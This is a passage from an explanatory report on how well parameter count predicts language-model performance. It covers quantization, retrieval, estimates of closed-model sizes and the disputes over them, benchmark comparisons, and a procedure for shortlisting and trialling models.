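| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 | 89, 58 | 82, 32 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.2 | 96, 92 | 89, 77 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 78, 53 | 87, 29 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 | 95, 91 | 90, 87 |

Every model with under 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of its correct definitions at the lowest precision tested, while most models above 3 billion held up well. Parameter count predicted how well a model kept its correct definitions (ρ = 0.72), but vocabulary size did not (ρ = 0.12). In five of the six families with several sizes, the larger model was damaged less.

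The loss is easy to miss because the text stays fluent. At full precision, Granite 1B's output correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. After compression, its output suggested "dirge" might be a misspelling of "dire" but still used the word in sentences, including one about taking a dirge through Europe. Compression also did more damage to rare words than to common ones in all eight of the smallest models, and significantly more in six.

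Perplexity, the usual check on a compressed model, didn't show how many definitions a model had lost. Compression raised it by 47.6% in a model that lost 43.6% of its definitions and by 44.7% in one that lost only 3.6%.

Both patterns have exceptions. Three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters became unusable at Q2_K, writing little or nothing that made sense, and a fourth lost 43% of its definitions. Singh and colleagues also cite a study of 8B and 9B models in which accuracy fell more on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones, so a subject's rarity may not always predict how much accuracy a model loses.

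The popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, caused no significant loss in any model with at least 1 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found a large loss at 4 bits, but their models had no spare capacity and they used a different compression method. Dictionary words are also fairly common knowledge compared with a small town's founding year. I expect a 4-bit copy to lose more on questions like those in Li's upper tiers, though this study didn't test them.

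### Do search tools make stored facts unimportant?

A model that can look up a founding year doesn't need to store it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the models were no longer weaker on rare facts. Giving them three paragraphs found by an ordinary search program also helped, especially on questions about rare facts, although the program found the right paragraph slightly less often for rarer facts.

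Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further by trying to keep facts out of the model altogether. Before training, a program replaced names in the text with placeholders such as "PERSON184", so the model couldn't connect facts to particular people or places. Without documents, the resulting models answered factual questions at close to random guessing. But with passages from a Wikipedia search, a 1.7-billion-parameter model of this kind scored 63.4% on TriviaQA, compared with 52.8% for a matching model trained on the original text. Stored facts may even interfere with a model's use of the evidence it is given.

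The experiment was small, however. The models trained on only 10 billion tokens, so the ordinary one had little knowledge to lose, and the team fine-tuned both on each test, so the scores aren't zero-shot. Reading skill also depended on size in one family of models trained without names, where accuracy on questions about a supplied passage rose from 16.1% at 135 million parameters to 22.0% at 360 million and 59.8% at 1.7 billion. In a second family, accuracy was 58.0% at 1 billion and 53.9% at 3 billion, so reading may need far fewer parameters than storing a broad range of facts.

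Tests on much larger models also support the objection. On the Japanese finance exams, two models with about a trillion parameters scored lowest once every model could search the web. Someone who connects a model to a reliable search tool or set of documents can therefore give parameter count much less weight when the task is to find facts.

The objection is weaker for zero-shot tests, which usually provide no tools, and for models that run offline. A phone or a cheap laptop can usually hold only a small model, often in compressed form. Such a model stores fewer rare facts to begin with, and severe compression removes more of what it has learned, so its users have the most to gain from adding documents to the prompt.

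## What can be said about closed models of unknown size?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their closed models, so the strongest models are missing from most studies of size and performance. Researchers have three ways to estimate these counts, but the estimates for a single model can differ severalfold. Two of the methods infer size from what a model can recall, so their results can't be used to test whether size predicts scores.

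### Sizes that companies have disclosed

The main recent exception is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In November 2025 Musk told investors that the planned Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That puts the two older models at 3 trillion each. According to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, the model underlying Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, and Grok 4.5 reportedly rivals Anthropic's Claude Opus.

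Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December 2026. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that xAI has been training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters and that Musk hasn't specified which will become Grok 5. Nobody outside the company can check his figures, but they are among the few we can use to test a size estimate.

### Estimating size from serving speed and price

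A larger model needs more computation for each token, so it tends to be slower and more expensive to run. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used this relationship to estimate the size of GPT-4o for Epoch AI.

Erdil estimated the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their speed and price. At the time, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil assumed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI hasn't published, and used an Epoch model of how fast and cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, at $3 per chip per hour. To run comfortably at over 100 tokens per second, GPT-4o would have to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion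 parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens per second, and cost $15, so Erdil guessed 400 billion.

Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Any error in the GPT-4 figure carries over to it, and it also depends on OpenAI's profit margin and on how efficiently its software uses the chips. Scaling down from GPT-4 also assumes that GPT-4o uses a similar share of its parameters for each token. Speed depends mainly on the parameters used for each token, so a sparser model could be much larger and run just as fast.

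### Why leading models shrank after GPT-4

OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and, by Erdil's figure, 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. At that pace, the leading models would have had close to 10 trillion by the end of 2024. Instead they shrank to roughly a tenth of GPT-4's size.

Erdil's main explanation is that demand grew after ChatGPT became popular. Companies spent much more on running models, which made it worthwhile to overtrain small ones. The Chinchilla result and distillation also favored smaller models. Reasoning models write many tokens that users never read, which gave developers another reason to make each token cheap. Developers could also put more computation into training by generating better synthetic text, without making the model larger.

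Epoch AI tested many models on GPQA Diamond with a zero-shot prompt that asked them to think step by step. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%, GPT-4 Turbo 43% and GPT-4o 49%. If Erdil's estimate is right, GPT-4o scored 16 percentage points higher than GPT-4 with almost 90% fewer parameters.

Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that the largest sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Grok 3 and Grok 4 fit the first forecast, but nobody can check it properly while most companies keep their models' sizes secret.

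### Estimating size from knowledge of rare facts

Bojie Li's test of obscure facts gives a second method. Li turned the line fitted to open-weight models around, to calculate size from a score:

size in billions = 10^((score − 24.2) / 15.9)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. The exponent is 58.4 / 15.9 = 3.67, which gives about 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

This calculation magnifies errors, because a 5-point difference in the score doubles the estimated size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li tested it by estimating the size of each open-weight model from a fit to the others. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three. The worst estimates put a 70-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA at about 490 billion and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

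Li therefore gives a 90% range that extends 3.2-fold in each direction. Even this range is probably too narrow for the largest closed models, because the fit includes very few models with a trillion parameters or more and none above 1.6 trillion. The line has to extend well beyond the data to reach GPT-5.5.

Li's estimates of 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4 are about a third below the 3 trillion Musk stated, but his figure is well within the estimates' ranges. This is encouraging, but two similar models from one company are a weak test.

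### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, gave much larger estimates, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. Two researchers, Sturb and LawrenceC, reran Li's code and found two serious problems.

The first was in the scoring. That version took off a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative average on a tier of hard questions. According to the paper, negative averages stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. Small models often guess wrong, so this floor raised their scores the most and flattened the line relating score to size. On a flatter line, the same lead in score implies a larger model, so each extra 10 points multiplied the estimated size by about 4.8 with the floor, compared with about 2.3 without it.

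The second problem was flawed questions. The two researchers flagged 131 of the 1,400 (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, most of them hard ones. About a quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name that several researchers share.

After they fixed both problems, the estimate for the top closed models fell from around 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They took the drop as evidence that the estimates depend too much on choices about method, and didn't present 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5.

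Li agreed in a public reply, explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without any review, and conceded that the method can't yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. Li also recalculated the results under different scoring rules. The table shows the versions that used all 89 open-weight models then in the fit.

| Points for a wrong answer | Negative tier averages | R² on open-weight models | Estimate for GPT-5.5 (trillions) |
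|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None possible | 0.908 | 7.6 |
| -0.5 | Raised to zero | 0.920 | 8.3 |
| -0.5 | Kept | 0.878 | 3.1 |
| -1 | Raised to zero, as in the first version | 0.917 | 8.8 |
| -1 | Kept | 0.784 | 1.9 |

Li originally chose the settings that best fit the open-weight models. But the settings in the first four rows all fit those models well, and their estimates for GPT-5.5 range from 3.1 to 8.8 trillion parameters. A good fit to models of known size evidently isn't enough to determine the size of a much stronger one.

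The revised paper credits Sturb and LawrenceC. It gives zero points for a wrong answer, so no average can be negative and the floor no longer matters. Li also removed 89 flawed questions. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The replicators' figure is at the bottom of this range.

The range accounts for how far open-weight models scatter around the line, but not for the choice of scoring rule, which Li found can change estimates by another factor of two or three. In an earlier reply, Li used the same zero-penalty rule and got 7.6 trillion. Removing the flawed questions changed the estimates by less than 5%, so most of the drop to 4.7 trillion must come from other changes to the calculation.

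### Refusals make newer Claude models look smaller

Because refusals score zero, they also lower a model's estimated size. The table shows this for Anthropic's Claude Opus models without thinking.

| Model | Score (%) | Estimated size (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1 | 892 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5 | about 1,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6 | 538 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 236 |

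If these estimates were accurate, Anthropic would have cut its Opus model to less than a fifth of its size in two releases. Li attributes the lower estimates to the later versions refusing to answer much more often. Declining about one in six of the questions that Opus 4.6 answered correctly would be enough to explain Opus 4.8's 11.6-point lower score. When Li deducted some points for wrong answers, so that refusing scored better than guessing wrong, the models mostly returned to the expected order. The estimates for cautious models are therefore best read as minimum sizes.

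Wrong answers can also suggest whether two closed models are the same size. Li took the rare-fact questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often their wrong answers matched. Answers from different companies' models almost never matched. Those from GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro matched 56% of the time, which suggests that the two share the same parameters and that the Pro version does more work on each answer. The rate was under 10% between successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the model each time. Each comparison rests on between 7 and 71 shared errors, so these results are only suggestive.

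### Estimating a minimum size from famous texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, used texts that almost every developer's training data should contain many times, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. If all models have seen the same texts about equally often, differences in how well they remember them should mostly reflect size. The method has four steps:

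1. Nikolić took passages of 4 to 24 words from 37 famous texts and asked each model for the next word. Each passage went into five differently worded prompts, and the model got credit if any of its five answers was right.
2. The same test on four obscure recent works measured how well each model predicts words it probably hasn't memorized. Nikolić recorded accuracy on the famous texts both with and without subtracting this baseline.
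3. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, combined the resulting 444 numbers into a single index. Nikolić fitted the index to the sizes of 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters (R² = 0.95). When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two, so half of the estimate serves as one minimum size.
4. Nikolić also compared the closed model with each of the 19 open-weight models, text by text. The largest one that it beat by a statistically significant margin gives a second minimum.

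The published figure is the larger of the two minimums. Nikolić checked the method on 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models. The minimum never exceeded a model's true total size but was often far below it, and ranged from 11% to 86% of that size. It was 405 billion parameters for Kimi K2.5 and 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which each have a trillion.

Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't remember more than a dense model with the same total size, so the estimate shouldn't be too high. WizardLM-2, one of the 16, is a counterexample. It has 176 billion parameters, but the fitted curve gave 302 billion, and only the halving brought the estimate below the true size. The minimums are probably right in most cases, but they aren't guaranteed.

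Among 21 closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest minimum size, at 433 billion parameters. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all had a minimum of 111 billion, and Nikolić suggested that OpenAI may have stopped adding parameters and improved its models in other ways. The identical figures are weak evidence for this because they come from the fourth step, which can only return the size of one of the 19 comparison models. One of those, Cohere's Command A, has 111 billion parameters. The next two sizes up are 124 and 405 billion, so three models of quite different sizes could get the same minimum.

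### How well the three methods agree

The table compares the estimates. The rare-facts estimates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 come from applying Li's formula to the models' published scores.

| Model | Speed and price | Rare facts (90% range) | Famous texts (minimum) | Stated by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200B | 390B (120B to 1.2T) | 111B | |
| GPT-4.1 | | 2.2T (0.7T to 6.9T) | 111B | |
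| GPT-5.4 | | 1.1T (0.3T to 3.4T) | 111B | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | | 49B (15B to 160B) | 405B | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking in the rare-facts test | | 1.6T (0.5T to 5.1T) | 433B | |
| Grok 4 | | 2.0T (0.6T to 6.3T) | | 3T |

Most of the figures are compatible, but mainly because the ranges are so wide. Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception, since its minimum size estimated from famous texts is more than twice the top of its range estimated from rare facts. The model refused 85% of the questions in one of Li's harder tiers, so the rare-facts estimate is almost certainly too low.

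For GPT-4o, all three methods are consistent with a size of a few hundred billion parameters. For GPT-4.1, one method gives a minimum of 111 billion and another gives a best estimate 20 times that. Someone choosing a model could reasonably conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, but couldn't tell whether it is larger than GPT-5.4.

### The LALA study and its guessed sizes

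Some researchers guess the sizes of closed models so they can include them in a correlation. Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) show in *The LALA Benchmark* how much the result can depend on those guesses.

Eleven linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 open-ended questions with ideal answers. In one question, a speaker announces a long backstory and gets the reply "Drop the lore man." A complete answer must explain that the reply could mean "tell me" or "leave it out." The team gave 17 models the questions without any solved examples, and six of the experts scored every answer from 0 to 2. The scores below are percentages of the maximum.

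The three highest-scoring models were closed: Claude Fable 5 (72.3%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (64.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59.9%). The best open-weight model was Gemma 4 31B (51.1%), ahead of DeepSeek R1 (49.1%), which is more than 20 times as large.

The team used estimated sizes for the three closed models to calculate a correlation across all 17 models. Size correlated with the average score at r = 0.56 (ρ = 0.68), and both results were statistically significant. Among the 14 open-weight models, whose sizes are known, size did not correlate significantly with any measure of answer quality. The apparent effect of size depended on the three closed models, which had the highest scores.

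The 14 models don't show that size is irrelevant, though. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be significant, so a study this small would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more than half the time. The sample also includes two base models that scored under 3%. One of them, DeepSeek V3 Base, is the largest in the group at 671 billion parameters, and its low score reduces the correlation for reasons unrelated to size.

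Comparing models with similar training gives a clearer picture:

| Type of model | Ministral 3, 14B (%) | DeepSeek, 671B (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 34.9 | 40.5 | 5.6 |
| Reasoning | 29.7 | 49.1 | 19.4 |

Post-training raised the scores by at least 27 points at both sizes. The 48-fold gap in size made no difference to the base models' scores, a small difference to the tuned models' and a large difference to the reasoning models'. Size also mattered most among reasoning models in the studies of medical abstracts and specialist triage. But the models in the two columns come from different developers, so their training differs too.

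Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training adds separate skills one at a time and doesn't create a general ability to analyze language. The gap between base and tuned models is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the base models had shorter output limits and may not have treated the questions as requests.

Missing answers also affected some scores, though only slightly where experts did the grading. Of the 4,012 answers they graded, 41 were blank and scored zero, including 22 from the Ministral base model and six from Claude Fable 5. Removing every question that any model left blank changed no score by more than 1.3 points.

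Missing answers mattered much more in a second run, in which the models answered up to ten rewordings of 222 of the questions and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers. The Ministral reasoning model gave no readable answer to 35.5% of the prompts. Counting these as zero, it scored 19.3%, while the instruction-tuned version scored 27.9%. On the questions where it gave at least one usable answer, it scored 29.8%, slightly above the instruction-tuned version's 28.3%. Safety filters blocked 47 of Fable's answers in the same run.

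Sol's ranking of the models was nearly identical to the experts' (ρ = 0.99), so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on the grader. But the experts could see which model had written each answer, and Sol graded its own answers along with the others.

### A size inferred from scores can't test whether size predicts scores

A correlation between reasoning scores and sizes estimated with Li's formula doesn't show that larger closed models reason better. The formula estimates the logarithm of a model's size by subtracting 24.2 from its rare-facts score and dividing by 15.9, and neither step changes a correlation. If someone estimated the sizes of 20 closed models this way and correlated the logarithms with scores on a reasoning test, the result would be exactly the correlation between the two test scores. A positive result would show that models that know more rare facts also tend to reason better,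 which could be because of size, better training text or a richer developer.

The size estimates can also introduce errors. Li's formula gives Claude Opus 4.8 a smaller size than Opus 4.5 because Opus 4.8 refuses more questions, so a chart based on these estimates could make Opus 4.8 look like a small model that performs very well.

Nikolić's fitted estimates have the same problem, since they come from next-word accuracy. Estimates from speed and price are less circular, but price can still reflect performance because a company can charge more for a better model. Guesses based on reputation may be the worst, because people tend to assume that the best models are the largest. To predict how a closed model will do on another task, it makes more sense to use its test scores directly than to convert them into a size first.

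### Open-weight and closed models on the same tests

Open-weight and closed models can be compared on the same questions without estimating the closed models' sizes. In Epoch AI's older comparison, OpenAI's o1 beat the best open-weight model of the time, Microsoft's 14B Phi-4, by 20 points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 points on the hardest problems in MATH. These gaps partly reflect training, since o1 is a reasoning model and Phi-4 isn't. Among models that answered without long reasoning, the best open-weight ones were close to GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o and the 123B Mistral Large 2 both scored 49%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 51%.

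*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer comparison. The researchers worked with the institute that sets the exams and used its restricted question files from 2019 to 2024, which are less likely than public tests to have leaked into training data. The table covers about 3,200 text-only, five-option questions from each of the two exams, which students take after their second and fifth years.

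| Model | Total parameters (billions) | First exam (%) | Second exam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | 99.3 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 99.1 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 98.8 | 95.7 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 120 | 97.3 | 93.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 20 | 94.2 | 89.6 |
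| Average student | | 71.2 | 74.7 |

The closed models lead GLM-5 by less than 3 points on either exam. Within OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family, the larger of the two models scores 3 to 4 points higher. Size predicts scores less consistently across developers. On the first exam, the 20B gpt-oss model nearly matches Mistral Large 3, which is 34 times as large.

Scores on the exams are close to the maximum, so a small difference in score can mean a large difference in the number of errors. On the second exam, GLM-5 got about 116 questions wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 37. Cirkel and colleagues also compared the models on questions that at least two of the leading models had missed. The second exam had 323 of these. Gemini scored 89%, Claude Opus 4.6 83% and GPT-5.4 80%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 60% and Mistral Large 3 scored 54%. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the differences between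 the models, but the closed models' lead is large.

GLM-5's published score of 52% on this subset can't be right if its overall score is correct. It would mean 155 wrong answers on the subset, more than its overall score implies for the whole exam.

The gap between closed and open-weight models was also wide on LALA, where no model scored near the maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol, the weakest of the three closed models, was 9 points ahead of Gemma 4 31B, and Claude Fable 5 was 21 points ahead. The sizes of the closed models are unknown, so neither study can show how much of their lead comes from having more parameters.

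## Can specifications be used to choose or forecast a model?

A buyer can use specifications to narrow the choice to a few models, but not to identify the best of them. Training text, training computation, release date and price each add some predictive information beyond parameter count. Scores on similar tests are usually a better guide, and a trial on the buyer's own cases is the best one. Forecasting is harder because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and trends can speed up or slow down without warning.

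### What other specifications add to size

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues collected the published details of 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each model they recorded its size, the number of training tokens, and design choices such as the number of layers and the share of code, web pages and books in the training text. Few developers release their full training text, so the team also had each model write thousands of passages from an empty prompt. The style and subjects of those passages gave a rough picture of the model's training text.

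The team then built two predictors. One used only size and token count, and the other could use every recorded feature. The table shows each predictor's average error on models left out of the fitting. The first column shows the error from always guessing the median score.

| Zero-shot test | Median guess (points) | Size and tokens (points) | All features (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 11.98 | 4.76 | 4.10 |
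| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

On MMLU, size and token count removed 60% of the error, and all the other features removed another 5.5%. The extra features helped on every test, removing 3% to 28% of the remaining error. On ANLI, where the GPT-3 models had barely beaten random guessing at any size, predicting the median score was more accurate than using either predictor.

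The gain from design choices is probably modest because the features are coarse. For example, the share of code in a training set doesn't reflect the code's quality. The study also covered only base models, so it couldn't measure the effect of post-training, which can change a score by tens of points.

Training computation, which combines model size and the amount of training text, predicts performance well within a model family. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto combined eight benchmark scores into one measure of general ability. Within each family, ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computation (R² above 0.9). But a fit this close is easy to get when a family has only three to five sizes.

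The lines differ widely between families. At 10^23 operations, the line for Llama 2 gives an ability of 0.12, and the line for Meta's older OPT models gives -0.15. By these lines, an OPT model would need roughly 100 times as much computation to reach 0.12. Training computation is therefore a poor way to compare models from different developers or years.

How useful a release date is depends on the task. For models of a given size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose about 2 points a month, while recall of rare facts hardly improved. Price is available even for closed models, and Dai and Fan found that it correlates with how far a model can count. But companies also set prices for commercial reasons.

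### How well a model compresses new text

A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because it can give likely words short codes. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, used this to compare base models without asking them any questions. If p is the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, the compression rate is

100 × (−Σ log₂ p) / (8 × number of bytes in the text)

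A rate of 10% means that the ideal compressed file would be a tenth of the original size. The rate is a form of loss measured per byte rather than per token, which allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

The team gathered 7,000 samples of text published shortly before July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. Across 80 base models with up to 36 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the compression rate on papers and code and zero-shot accuracy on MMLU was -0.88 (95% range -0.94 to -0.78), which is negative because a lower compression rate is better.

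This is one of the strongest predictors of a zero-shot score, but much of its strength may come from size. A smooth curve based on total parameter count accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression:

compression rate = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328

P is the size in billions of parameters. Models typically differ from this curve by 0.29 points, and the curve falls by 0.32 points between 8 and 16 billion parameters. So the scatter among models of the same size is about as large as the effect of doubling the size.

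Compression is most useful for finding models that are unusually good or bad for their size. Qwen3.5 4B compresses the 14 kinds of text to 6.98% on average, better than Llama 2 13B at 7.23%. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 32B both average 6.79%, even though the OLMo model is four times as large.

Models that compress code unusually well for their overall level are no better or worse than others at compressing news (ρ = -0.02), so it helps buyers to compare compression rates on text like their own. The method covers only base models, and it can't show how well a model follows instructions after post-training.

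### Scores on other benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues built on the fact that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. They gathered eight benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the scores that capture the most variation between models. One sum captured nearly 80% of the variation. It gives positive weight to all eight tests, most to school mathematics (0.55) and least to TruthfulQA (0.08), so the team called it general ability. A second sum, which emphasizes mathematics and programming, and a third, which mostly reflects programming, brought the total to about 97%.

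Their observational scaling law uses these sums, written S, to connect three things:

- S ≈ θ × log C + ν connects ability to training computation C. Each family has its own θ and ν.
- B ≈ γ · S connects ability to the error B on a standard benchmark, with the same γ for every family.
- σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β · S + α connects ability to the error E on a new task, again with the same β and α for every family. The function σ⁻¹ straightens out an S-curve.

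Model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into ability, so a forecaster can estimate S from a model's benchmark scores without knowing its size or training computation. After testing 10 to 20 models on the new task and fitting β and α, the forecaster can predict the new-task score of any other model with standard benchmark scores, including closed models.

The team tested the law by fitting it to weak models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. Fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, it accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. It also worked for tasks on which scores seem to jump suddenly, as GPT-3's did on addition. Results from dozens of models of intermediate sizes showed that such a jump was a smooth S-curve, which the law could predict using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B.

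The approach should work less well for models with narrow training. DeepSeek's 7B student solves more than half of AIME problems, but it labeled almost every medical abstract as describing a relationship. No single ability score can describe both results. Ruan and colleagues found similar patterns among instruction-tuned models, but they studied models from before long reasoning became common.

The benchmarks also must not be saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without having seen the answers. MMLU still separates small models, but it is almost no help to a buyer comparing the strongest ones.

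### How often does the larger model win?

Suppose that scores rise by 8 points per tenfold increase in size, as Trott and colleagues found for false-belief stories, and that individual models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 8 points. The scatter is an assumption, but it is realistic because it would produce a correlation of 0.70 across a 2,500-fold range of sizes, and Singh and Vempati measured 0.74 across such a range.

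The gap between two models has more scatter than either model alone, 8 × √2 = 11.3 points. The chance that the larger one scores higher is then

P = Φ(8 × log₁₀(k) / 11.3)

Here k is how many times larger the bigger model is, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. For a model ten times the size, Φ(8 / 11.3) = Φ(0.71) = 76%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for Bojie Li's test of rare facts, where scores rise by 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size and scatter by about 4.9 points.

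| Size of the larger model | Larger model wins, typical task | Larger model wins, rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (9B against 7B) | 53% | 60% |
| 2 times | 58% | 76% |
| 4 times | 66% | 92% |
| 10 times | 76% | 99% |
| 100 times | 92% | over 99% |

On the typical task, choosing a 14B model over a 7B model because it is larger gets you the better model only slightly more than half the time, but on rare facts, even a twofold difference in size is a good guide to which model will do better.

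Trying several models of the same size and choosing the best often improves scores more than switching to a larger model. If the scores of five such models have a standard deviation of 8 points, the best should score about 9 points above their average. That is slightly more than the 8-point gain expected from a model ten times as large, and it needs no extra hardware.

### How many test cases separate two models?

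A fair trial gives both models the same cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them, so what matters is the share on which one is right and the other wrong. If this share is d and the true gap in accuracy is g, the number of cases needed is about

n = 7.85 × d / g²

Suppose a trial runs two models on the same cases, exactly one model is right on 20% of them, and one model is 3 percentage points more accurate overall. The trial needs 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.03², or about 1,700 cases, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

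| True gap | Cases needed at 20% disagreement |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 160 |
| 5 points | 630 |
| 3 points | 1,700 |
| 1 point | 15,700 |

If each model answered different questions, detecting a 3-point gap at around 70% accuracy would take about 3,700 cases per model. Giving the models the same questions cuts the number of questions needed by more than half.

By the same formula, HumanEval, which has 164 problems, can reliably separate two models only when their scores are about 10 points apart. MMLU has about 14,000 questions and can detect a 1-point gap. Close results are common even in large studies, and the leaders in the 41-model intent study were statistically tied.

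### Using size only to make a shortlist

These figures suggest a procedure in which size decides what a buyer can run and the trial decides what to choose.

1. Work out what fits. The weights take about (total parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8) gigabytes, so a 27B model at 4 bits needs about 14 GB plus working memory. The active parameter count is a better guide to speed.
2. List about five recent instruction-tuned models from different developers, most of them near the largest size that fits and at least one much smaller. Ignore size differences of less than about twofold. Add a reasoning model if the task takes several steps. If the task needs rare facts and the model can't search for them, favor the largest.
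3. Drop any model that is far behind on an unsaturated benchmark similar to the task.
4. Give the rest about 160 real cases with known answers, using the same zero-shot prompt and the compressed version that will actually run. Set a generous output budget and read some of the wrong answers, since a formatting problem can look like a weak model.
5. Run the best two or three on more cases if a smaller gap would matter. If they still can't be told apart, take the cheapest.
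6. Measure the chosen model again on new cases. If five equally good models take a 160-case test and disagree on 20% of cases, the winner's score will be about 3 points too high by luck alone.

The trial also depends on accurate reference answers. Two people who labeled the same medical abstracts agreed on 75% of them, and if labels are that uncertain, adding cases will not show which of two good models is better.

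### Forecasting from trends

Forecasters can't test a future model, so they extend trends. The trend in parameter count has been a poor guide because the leading models grew rapidly up to GPT-4 and then, by Erdil's estimates, shrank.

Release date predicts performance better than parameter count does, but the pace of improvement can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. That score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low.

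Loss trends can also break. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes these figures for METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

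Loss also failed to track ability during the slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

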